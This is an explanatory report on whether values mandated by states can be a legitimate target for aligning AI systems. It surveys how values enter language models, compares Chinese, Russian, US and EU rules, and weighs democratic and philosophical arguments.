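# Can values mandated by a state be a legitimate alignment target?

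## What it means for a state to set an AI system's values

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act on a chosen set of values or rules. The set a developer trains the system to follow is its alignment target. Companies have mostly chosen that target themselves, but some governments now want to influence it. China requires public generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and a Russian law of 2026 ties official status to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". In this report, a state mandate is a legal or official requirement about the values or viewpoints an AI system expresses. It may bind every public service or only set a condition for some benefit.

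In one hypothetical country, an elected parliament passes a law requiring public chatbots to support equality before the law. When a user asks whether courts should treat rich and poor defendants alike, the chatbot says they should. In another, the government orders chatbots not to describe a protest in the capital. When a user asks what happened in the square that day, the chatbot refuses to answer or changes the subject. Many people will feel that the first mandate is rightful and the second isn't. Explaining why is harder, and several obvious explanations fail when a detail of the cases changes.

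### How values get into a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, is first trained to predict how a piece of text continues. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that success at prediction does not make a model safe or useful. Developers therefore steer the model towards outputs that people judge acceptable. Values can enter before, during and after this steering.

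A state could begin to set a model's values by choosing the text it learns from. Much of that text comes from the web, and the opinions in it seem to influence the model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three families of open models and used other language models to sort the documents by political leaning. Only a few percent of documents leaned either way, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from about 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances the models took (r = 0.88), though this does not show that the text caused the models' stances.

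In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the causal effect of state media more directly. They took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen relatively little Chinese, and trained it further on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After only 6,400 articles, the new version's answers to questions in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original's almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the new version denied it and cited the "people's democracy". Training on other state-controlled news on the same topics, or on ordinary Chinese web text, shifted the answers in the same direction, but less.

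A government can shape a model without issuing any order about models, and without any AI company intending it. In CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million Chinese documents (1.64 percent of the Chinese part) that shared long runs of words with state-coordinated media. Only 12 percent of those documents came from a known government or news site; the rest had spread elsewhere. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extends the search for state media in training text to 136 countries and 114 languages. This kind of influence is not a mandate, but it can have some of the same effects. If censors have removed reports of the protest from the web, a model trained on web text may contain little information about it.

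Developers deliberately steer a model during post-training, when they tune it to answer in preferred ways. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, which follows, raters compare answers and the model learns to produce the sort they favoured. Both the raters and the people who instruct them bring their own views to this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its model absorbed the preferences of the paid raters, the researchers who wrote the raters' instructions, and the customers whose prompts made up the training data. The paper explicitly does not claim that any of these groups was the right source.

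A developer can also write the values down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to work from a list of principles; Fortune (2026) gives the example of choosing the response that is least racist or sexist. The company has since replaced the list with a long explanatory document. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that its content "directly shapes" Claude's behaviour. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to generate example conversations and responses that fit its values, and to rank possible responses, all of which can serve as training data for later versions. Anthropic also warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the text. The procedure doesn't depend on who wrote the document, so a ministry could supply "choose the response that treats citizens as equals before the law" or "choose the response that leaves out the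 protest".

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how far post-training can shift a model's values. They took 200 American survey questions on which the majority of Democrats and the majority of Republicans gave different answers. They then built eleven training sets from reworded versions of some of these questions, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. They fine-tuned a copy of the same small open model on each set, using the same training method throughout, so only the mix of opinions changed. Each copy's score was the number of its answers that matched the Democratic majority divided by the number that matched either majority. The scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.

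When the models answered without reasoning first, they also leaned further in a given direction than their training data did. This lean carried over, more weakly, to questions the training had not covered. It also passed to other models that learned from the first model's outputs, even on tasks with no explicit opinion questions, so a mandate on one model could affect models that no regulator had in mind.

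Developers can also set a model's values by accident. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion changed during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change, and did so quickly. Models trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, became neutral, while models trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, became more supportive of whatever the question was about. Both datasets are meant to make models better at following instructions, not to teach any particular ethics. Later preference training changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets differed mostly in style. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that disagreed in substance, preference training could shift the models' stances, though how far depended on the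 algorithm. The models were all small by current standards, and a forced choice on a survey is a limited measure of a value. Still, the experiments make it hard to believe that post-training inherently favors any particular politics.

After training, a chatbot's operator can still change what users see by adding standing instructions to every conversation, filtering questions or answers, or having the chatbot look things up in approved sources. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a companion to the company's public rules for model behaviour, distinguishes the model from surrounding layers such as monitoring and policy enforcement. It also cites a commitment never to use standing instructions in OpenAI's own products to compromise objectivity on purpose, which implies that such instructions could do so. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI, the maker of the chatbot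 Grok, has acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software steered it towards a specific political topic.

The limits of run-time control depend on how the model was trained. Liu and colleagues measured how often various interventions flipped a model's political preference. One of them, Override, had an average flip rate of 0.58 on models that were neutral after two rounds of training, but 0.02 on models that had leaned Republican through both rounds. In the example of the two invented countries, silence about one protest is a narrow demand that a filter may be enough to meet. Support for equality before the law has to show up in answers to questions nobody listed in advance, so a developer would probably have to retrain the model.

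### Which values, and who may decide

All of this concerns how to make a model follow a given set of values, which is a technical question. Which values those should be, and who is entitled to choose them, is a normative question. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that writers on alignment often confuse the two. In their view, training on human ratings and training on written principles are each compatible with both democracy and rule by experts, although the first can look democratic and the second can look like rule by experts. Philosophers can draft the principles or the raters' instructions, or the public can vote on them. Their contrast is between experts and the public, but the point also applies to states.

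The technical question gets most of the attention. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and that many use people's preferences as a stand-in. They write that the question of whose values to use hardly comes up. Yet technical success doesn't make a target legitimate. Engineers can succeed in making a chatbot stay silent about the protest, however cleverly the user asks, without showing that the silence is justified. The target may also be entirely legitimate when the engineering is poor, as with a chatbot that is inconsistent about equality before the law.

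More capable models won't close the gap either. OpenAI writes that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" on ethics and values. Steingrüber and Baum add that reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter, how much they matter, and whether such questions have a single correct answer. So nobody who sets a model's values can justify the choice simply by proving it correct. The democratic proposal is to justify it by giving the people affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum raise two difficulties for this proposal. Any voting procedure already assumes something contestable, such as that votes should be equal, and whatever everyone can agree on may be too thin to guide a model. For example, almost everyone accepts the phrase "equality before the law", but they start to disagree about what it means when a user asks about quotas.

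### Mandates, legitimacy and coercion

A mandate can prohibit certain outputs, as the order about the protest does, or require the system to express certain values, as the equality law does. Real rules often do both. The Chinese regulator's 2023 wording, as quoted by Gardels in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, covers both what generated content should embody and what it must not contain. The form of a mandate doesn't tell us whether it is rightful. The troubling example here is a prohibition, but the parliament could just as well forbid chatbots to help a landlord write an advertisement that excludes tenants by race, and the other government could require chatbots to call the protest a riot.

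"Legitimacy" is ambiguous. Normative legitimacy is the right to set rules for others, which the parliament has if its election and powers entitle it to legislate about what chatbots express. Perceived legitimacy is acceptance of an authority as rightful by the people it governs, which the second government has if most of its citizens believe it is entitled to order the silence. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) focuses on perceived legitimacy and separates it from alignment. A system can pursue good objectives while the public still asks "by what right" somebody set them. His main evidence is social media, where platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise but still faced a crisis of trust over why a handful of firms should make the rules.

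Conversely, citizens may approve of a chatbot that won't discuss certain topics partly because they don't know what it is leaving out. That approval is poor evidence that the state has a right to impose the silence.

Authority also needs to be distinguished from coercion. Steingrüber and Baum, drawing on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, treat authority as the power to give others reasons to obey, like a teacher's over pupils, and coercion as the power to restrict what others can do, like a police officer's. The parliament exercises authority when its law gives a reluctant developer a reason to retrain a chatbot. The second government coerces users when its order leaves them no practical way to find out what happened in the square.

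The qualification about practical ways matters in Steingrüber and Baum's own example, in which an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its user. If the user can switch to another assistant or walk to a shop, the refusal is no more coercive than a supermarket that stocks only vegan food. If the assistant has become the standard way to shop, by law or in practice, the refusal may well be coercive, and the coercer is whoever set the assistant's rules. By this test, whether a mandate coerces depends largely on the alternatives it leaves. A user whose chatbot won't discuss the protest can open another company's, but if the law silences every chatbot and the newspapers too, the user may have no other source. A rule that only gives certain models official status leaves more alternatives. But the equality law removes some as well, since a user who wants a public chatbot that argues for legal privilege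 can't have one. If the silent chatbot is wrong because it coerces, the parliament needs to justify its own coercion.

### What could separate the two chatbots

Winning elections may be necessary for a rightful mandate, but it doesn't seem to be enough. If the second government had also won a fair election by a landslide, its order about the protest would look hardly any better.

The difference may plausibly lie in the values themselves, because equality before the law is good and hiding a protest is bad. If a value's goodness is its whole justification, however, the parliament's approval adds nothing, and a company would have the same right to adopt that value. The disagreement over what the value requires would also return.

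A more promising difference is how each order affects citizens. Hiding the protest makes it harder for them to judge the government that hid it, and to vote it out. If their chatbot favours equality before the law, they can still argue with it and campaign to repeal the statute. That holds only as long as the chatbot will also explain the case against its own position. If officials enforce a prescription strictly enough, it becomes a prohibition on the opposing arguments.

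The dispute over real mandates involves four claims. Supporters hold that states have the right to decide which values AI systems express to their publics. Critics answer that mandates entrench censorship, which *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* defines for this setting as content restrictions that a government requires and companies carry out. The usual reply is that developers impose values just as much without a mandate. Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, made a similar point to Gardels when he said that every cultural zone censors different things. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* gives this reply some support, since a model's region of origin affects its training text, languages and moderation policies. The fourth claim is that neutrality would avoid the problem, because if a chatbot took no side, neither a parliament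 nor a company would need the right to choose one for it.

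## What the laws and official rules require

China, Russia and the United States have each written official rules about the values or viewpoints that language models express. The European Union's AI Act also refers to values but uses them differently. The details matter to the dispute because a rule that binds every chatbot in a country needs more justification than one about which chatbots a ministry buys.

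### China: a duty on every public service

China's mandate is the oldest and most detailed of these. Its values come from a list of twelve core socialist values that the Chinese Communist Party set out in 2012, before today's chatbots existed. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are goals for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law are for society; patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship are for individuals. Most elected parliaments could endorse that list, and the invented law on equality before the law would fit under several of its entries. The entries are so general that they settle very little until somebody decides what would violate them.

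In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft rule under which generated content "should embody core socialist values" (Hong Kong Free Press, *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values*, 2023). The Chinese central government's final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven agencies, including the internet regulator, the education ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, issued them jointly without a vote by the national legislature.

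Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It also forbids them to generate content that existing laws prohibit, including content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, undermines social stability, or is deemed to be "harming the nation's image". Many countries ban incitement to terrorism in some form, but a ban on harming the nation's image could also cover truthful content, such as an accurate account of how police broke up a protest.

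The Measures cover almost every stage at which values can enter a model. Article 4 also requires developers to work to prevent discrimination based on race, faith or sex when they choose training data and design algorithms. Later articles require them to write clear rules for the workers who label data. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training, and report it to the authorities.

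The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company or university that builds a model without offering it to the public is exempt. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can ask other bodies to take "technical measures", which presumably means blocking it.

Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures don't define this phrase, but a general chatbot that millions of people ask about the news would be hard to exclude.

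The final text was milder than the draft. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reports that the draft would have put every model through a government safety review and threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final Measures rely on the penalties in existing laws. Where those laws provide none, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Users may report a service that breaks the rules to the regulator. A user who thinks a chatbot has withheld something lawful can complain to the provider, but can report it to the regulator only if withholding the information breaks a rule.

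The Measures don't mention courts. Under China's general law on administrative lawsuits, a company can sue over a penalty, but courts can't hear a direct challenge to rules of this kind.

### How the Chinese standards test a model

Article 4 doesn't give engineers a way to check whether a model upholds what it requires, so technical standards provide one. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024. A provider that files with the regulator should assess its service against this document and submit a report. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

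Both documents list 31 kinds of risk. Eight come under the heading of content that violates the core socialist values:

- incitement to subvert state power
- harm to national security, national interests or the national image
- separatism, or threats to national unity and social stability
- terrorism and extremism
- ethnic hatred
- violence, obscenity and pornography
- false and harmful information
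- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit.

Discrimination has a separate heading. Friendship, dedication and the rule of law don't appear. Article 4 prescribes the values, but the standards measure respect for them by the absence of banned content, so a chatbot could pass without expressing support for any of the twelve.

The provider itself compiles at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 risks, with at least 50 for each core-values risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of every listed risk. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In a sample of at least 300 of each, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

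The 90 percent mark is lenient enough that a model can pass while giving banned answers to about half the questions on core values. Suppose a provider writes exactly 2,000 questions and includes only the minimum on core values, which is 8 × 50 = 400. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 200 of those, so the model can get 100 of them wrong and still score 90 percent if it gets everything else right. The refusal test is harder to pass, but it covers only questions the provider has already marked for refusal.

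The limit on refusals means a developer can't pass by making the chatbot decline every sensitive question. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The chatbot has to answer most of these questions, and its answers still mustn't harm the national image. Together, the tests seem to push developers towards answers that officials would accept, and so to prescribe some of what the chatbot says.

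The standards set categories and minimum numbers for the questions a model must refuse and those it must answer, but each provider writes and updates its own questions. A provider could therefore put a question about a protest in the capital among those the model must refuse, as a threat to social stability, or among the history questions it must answer.

Providers must also test their training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". In 2024 TC260 barred developers from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The corresponding section of the 2025 standard has no such clause, though developers must still filter their data. The 2024 document also required providers to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day.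 Providers now set the threshold themselves and must announce it.

It is unclear how binding these rules are. The T in the 2025 standard's number marks it as recommended, and the refusal thresholds are now in an appendix that is only "for reference". However, the 90 percent requirement is still in the main text, and the standard is partly meant to support filing, which is mandatory for providers of influential services. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter demands on such a competitive industry that releases models so quickly. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud were among the organisations that drafted the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

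China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement has intensified, driven by labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. China has also had separate rules for human-like AI services since 15 July 2026. However, a campaign about missing labels is poor evidence of how strictly regulators enforce socialist values.

### Russia: a condition of official status

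Russia ties support for AI development to its values. President Vladimir Putin signed the law on this support on 26 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. Some provisions start on 1 March 2027, according to CNews, in *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026).

*Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes how the law began as a much broader draft in March, which tried to cover the whole field, including the rights of individuals. Lawyers, businesses and even organisations close to the government criticised it as poorly drafted. A narrower bill replaced it in June, and the State Duma, the lower house, passed that bill in all three readings within two days in July, although the public consultation had been on a substantially different text.

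The law covers "large foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). This includes foreign models available to users in Russia. The check on values, however, applies only to models seeking one of two official statuses, "sovereign" or "national". For either status, a model must have a Russian developer, use Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and pass an assessment against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A national model may use foreign components, but a sovereign model must be developed by Russian companies at every stage, without foreign solutions.

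In return, a model with either status could take part in public procurement and major IT projects and use data from government systems, according to newspaper sources relayed by HotNews.ro in *Rusia va începe testarea modelelor AI pentru respectarea „valorilor tradiționale”*. On paper, a developer can forgo these benefits and skip the test, but the choice may be less free in practice. The main developers are Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and MTS, and Kuteynikov and Popovets point out that all four depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill.

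A presidential decree of 2022 lists the traditional values, including patriotism, strong families, human rights and freedoms, historical memory, and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The plan is to turn this list into a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, with the industry's help. This won't be easy, because someone will have to decide, for example, whether a chatbot fails if it advises a user to take the better-paid of two jobs.

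The Ministry of Digital Development is drafting the procedure with the FSB security service and the agency that controls technical exports. Under the proposed scheme, developers would hand over details of a model's architecture and filters. Accredited laboratories would then question the model and try to get around its safeguards, and the ministry would make the final decision. HotNews.ro reports that the companies won agreement for several organisations to carry out the tests. A ministry representative said the testing would use the expertise of Russian firms that have built tools to restrict prohibited searches online, so the first tests may focus mostly on banned content, as the Chinese ones do. In early October 2026 the government still hadn't adopted the procedure, so developers faced a legal standard without knowing how their models would be tested against it.

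Many Russian models also have Chinese origins. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using the weights (learned parameters) of Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, and T-Bank and MTS have built their models on Qwen too. A candidate for "national" status could therefore have values from its Chinese training. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, one model's political lean passed to others that learned from its outputs, so the worry is reasonable, though nobody has shown that this happened with these models.

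### The United States: a condition of federal purchase

The American mandate covers what the federal government buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

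The second principle, neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, with a large exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. The order also tells the budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing material such as the model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations. Read literally, these provisions would let a company sell the government a politically slanted model if it disclosed the slant, so to that extent neutrality is a disclosure requirement.

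The order is less even-handed in its examples. It describes DEI as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, but names no dogma from the political right. It lists critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism among DEI's concepts. Its cases of bad behaviour include an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which was a plain historical error. But Americans disagree about whether systemic racism exists and how much it explains.

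The order does not apply to private users, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private marketplace. A vendor might still retrain its ordinary product to avoid maintaining a separate version for the government.

Russell Vought's (2025) budget office memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It covers every language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where Vought only encourages agencies to apply it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary card describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. For some uses, such as a chatbot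 that serves the public, an agency may also ask about training, filters and tests for political bias.

Unlike the Chinese standards, the memorandum sets no pass mark. The main evidence about a model comes from the company selling it, and Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for allowing this self-evaluation and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. But an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and the order makes the vendor pay to remove the model. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

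In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, released the first draft of a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The industry strongly resisted it. According to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the June version kept the principles but dropped the reference to DEI. It also required the government to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before charging the vendor for the model's removal.

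GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it replaces the old principles with a single duty to use reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. It also drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". But FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and for "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. Vendors have fewer stated obligations under the final clause, but officials have more freedom to decide what counts as ideological. The executive order behind the clause remains in force. Stakeholders who spoke to Will (2026) for *'Hallelujah'* were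 relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

MeriTalk reports in *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* that the clause, which took effect on 19 October, also requires contractors to disclose whether anyone has modified a model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. A developer that had tuned a model to pass the Chinese tests would have to disclose this before selling that version to an American agency.

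The executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a citizen who thinks an agency's chatbot has become less truthful has no remedy under it. A contractor can contest the termination of its contract under ordinary federal contract law.

### The European Union: values without prescribed answers

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI Act in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its first recital refers to Union values, and under Article 1 one of the Act's purposes is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. The EU's founding treaty lists the Union's values: human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. Freedom, democracy, equality and the rule of law are also among China's twelve core socialist values.

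The resemblance ends there, because recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves, and no article requires a chatbot to express or defend the Union's values. Under the Act, a chatbot may tell a user that the Union was a mistake and that Hungary or Ireland should leave it.

The Act mostly regulates how companies build AI systems and what people use them for. It bans certain practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm. It requires companies to make sure users know when they are talking to a machine. It classes systems designed to influence how people vote as high-risk and imposes the same documentation and human oversight duties whichever party a system favours.

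The EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models could put pressure on how a model answers. Providers of these models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include negative effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole. Kuteynikov and Popovets note that the EU presumes such risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though a provider can rebut the presumption. A provider that finds its model regularly encourages users to harass a minority may well have to act, for example by retraining it. An ambitious regulator could try to stretch the broad phrase "society as a whole" to cover opinions. But a company could challenge that in court, since the EU's judges can review the Commission's decisions and fines and can annul provisions of the Act itself.

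Most of the AI Act is not a state mandate about values under the definition used here. Its bans on certain practices come closest, but they concern harm to users far more than the opinions a model expresses.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the rules, but only testing the models can show how they behave. A developer may, out of caution, train its chatbot to refuse far more than the Chinese standard demands, or may pass the test with a model that later answers freely. An American vendor may change only its paperwork.

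| | China | Russia | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopted it, and how | Seven government agencies, after publishing a draft | Parliament, with three Duma readings in two days; the president signed it | The president, by order; the budget office and GSA added the terms | Parliament and Council, by legislation |
| Prohibition or prescription | Both in the Measures; mainly prohibition in the tests | Prescription in the law; the tests are undecided | Both: truthfulness, and no undisclosed ideological slant | Prohibits some practices; prescribes no viewpoint |
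| Which users it reaches | Everyone who uses a public service in mainland China | Users of models with official status | Federal staff, and the public where an agency offers a chatbot | People throughout the Union, though the duties aren't about opinions |
| How precise it is | Exact pass marks, broad categories, no published questions | A list of values without a test | Broad principles without a pass mark | Detailed on risk, silent on opinions |
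| Who checks compliance | The provider or an assessor it hires; regulators oversee filing | Laboratories, then the ministry, under the proposed scheme | Vendors supply evidence; agencies may test | Providers, the Commission and national authorities |
| Whether a court can review it | Penalties, yes; a direct challenge to the Measures, no | Unclear until the government adopts the procedure | The order creates no right to sue; contractors can contest termination | Yes, both decisions and the Act |

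The first row is hard to reconcile with a democratic defense of these mandates. Trump's election gives the American order some claim to authority, but Congress never voted on its account of neutrality. The Russian parliament did vote, but so quickly that it had little time to debate what the values would mean for a chatbot. The EU's law is the clearest example of ordinary legislation in an elected assembly, and it doesn't prescribe models' views.

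China's 95 percent threshold is less objective than it sounds, because it sets only how often a model must refuse questions that somebody has already classified as unacceptable, and that classification is a political judgment. A future Russian benchmark and an American test of "unsolicited ideological content" would also depend on such judgments. In all three countries the executive decides what the values require, at least at first.

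The lists of values are little help in telling legitimate mandates from others, because democracy and equality are on both the Chinese list and the European one. The rules differ much more in which chatbots they cover. An American who dislikes what a federal agency's chatbot tells her can use another one at home, and a Russian can, for now, use a model without official status. In mainland China, every lawful public chatbot is under the same duty. Someone there who thinks the regulator has misinterpreted "harmony" can't avoid that interpretation by switching providers, and has to complain to the authorities that enforce it.

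## The argument that states have the authority to choose

A government that sets a chatbot's values owes its citizens an explanation of why the choice belongs to the state, and not to the company that built the chatbot or the person who uses it. Defenders of mandates can offer one in four steps:

1. A language model has to express some values, so somebody has to choose them.
2. Reasonable people disagree about which values are right, and no moral theory settles the disagreement.
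3. A fair political procedure can settle it instead.
4. The state is the body that has such a procedure.

All four are plausible, but they support less than most mandates need.

### Testing the steps

Somebody has to supply the examples or principles that a model learns from. For this reason *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes the usual training techniques as containing "an unavoidable political philosophy", even though they look like engineering. But different models can be given different values, just as supermarkets can each choose their own stock without a ministry choosing it for them. To show that the choice must be made collectively, a defender of mandates has to name a matter on which differences between models would do harm. Helping users make nerve gas is one, since a rule against it doesn't protect people if some chatbots still help. It's much less obvious that every chatbot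 has to be trained to treat patriotism the same way.

The claim about disagreement is easier to defend. Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles for AI, rather than true ones, that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. Steingrüber and Baum similarly argue that nobody can justify a model's values by proving them correct. They call the result a "justificatory gap", which a political decision is supposed to fill.

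The gap covers values, but mandates often cover facts as well. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite surveys in which the typical respondent in a rich country underestimates how many of the world's children are vaccinated. A vote would not change that number. They want every model to meet a fixed minimum of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for local values only above it. They also warn that a fair negotiation among people with destructive values may endorse those values. The minimum is itself a choice that needs defending, and they acknowledge the objection that it is culturally loaded. Even if it is, facts still differ from values, so a parliament that can decide how a chatbot should weigh privacy against security still can't decide whether police opened fire in a public square.

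A political procedure is also not the only way to fill the gap. Steingrüber and Baum point to "maximise expected choiceworthiness", a rule defended by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. Without a vote, experts give each moral theory a probability, score each option according to each theory, and choose the option with the highest weighted sum. Suppose they give 70 percent to a theory on which a blunt answer is better than a gentle one by 10 points, and 30 percent to a theory on which it is worse by 40. The sum is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the model should be gentle, even though bluntness is better on the likelier theory. The rule has difficulties too, because somebody must set the probabilities and decide that a point on one theory is worth as much as a point on another. Still, a defender of mandates needs to explain why a political decision is better than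 this rule.

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and a Google colleague, Geoff Keeling, consider two common proposals: that AI should follow human intentions, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think both give too little guidance to systems that serve many different parties. Their deeper objection is that neither takes seriously the need to justify an AI system's behavior to the people it affects, who may hold quite different beliefs about value. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to help her write a public complaint about her landlord. She has a claim to help, and the landlord has a claim not to be defamed. A developer who asks only what would be helpful, or which moral theory is most likely to be true, hasn't given the landlord a reason he could accept. Gabriel and Keeling hold that the right alignment target is whatever principles a fair process for handling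 such claims produces.

This supports a public procedure but doesn't show that the state should run it. Bashir objects that Gabriel "largely brackets who controls the procedures", which is the central question for a state mandate. A company, a university or an international body could also run a fair process.

The case for the state is that only it can speak for a whole political community. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for national models, using Denmark as its example. It claims that a public model has a democratic legitimacy no commercial one can have, and that commercial developers, who design their models to work everywhere, are "fully accountable nowhere". Abiri makes a similar point about the institutions that companies set up to look fair. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts and issues reasoned opinions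 like a court. That may make the decisions less arbitrary, but it doesn't justify Meta making rules for public speech at all. He therefore wants AI rules to be made in institutions that a community already recognises.

A state can have such institutions without using them. A parliament's procedure gives authority to what the parliament decides, but not to decisions officials make without it. Seven agencies issued China's Measures, and a president issued the American order. Even a real vote may give little guidance on how chatbots should behave. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) points out that voting is easy to make fair and inclusive but doesn't collect detailed information. If a party that promises "traditional values" wins in a landslide, an engineer still doesn't know what a model should say to a teenager who wants to leave the family church. As a remedy,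 the paper proposes that any user should be able to trace a model's behaviour back to the public decision that authorised it, a demanding standard that none of the existing mandates comes close to meeting. In China, the behaviour can be traced only to a question bank that the provider wrote itself.

One way to avoid some of this is to use the laws a legislature has already passed. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues for a "law-first approach". Existing statutes have been through a legislative procedure, and they settle many questions, such as whether a chatbot may help with fraud. But free countries mostly do not regulate opinions, so a model that follows their laws closely will still have to get its views on patriotism from somewhere else.

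### An equal say

If the state's procedure is to settle the matter, it has to be a good one, and for democrats what makes it good is that everyone had an equal say. The American philosopher Thomas Christiano develops this view in detail in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book starts from the idea that justice requires that ordinary people can see that their institutions treat them as equals. People disagree about what equal treatment involves, and each tends to judge in favour of their own interests. If one group's judgement always prevailed, everyone else would have reason to suspect that their interests counted for less. An equal vote is a form of equality that people can see even when they lose.

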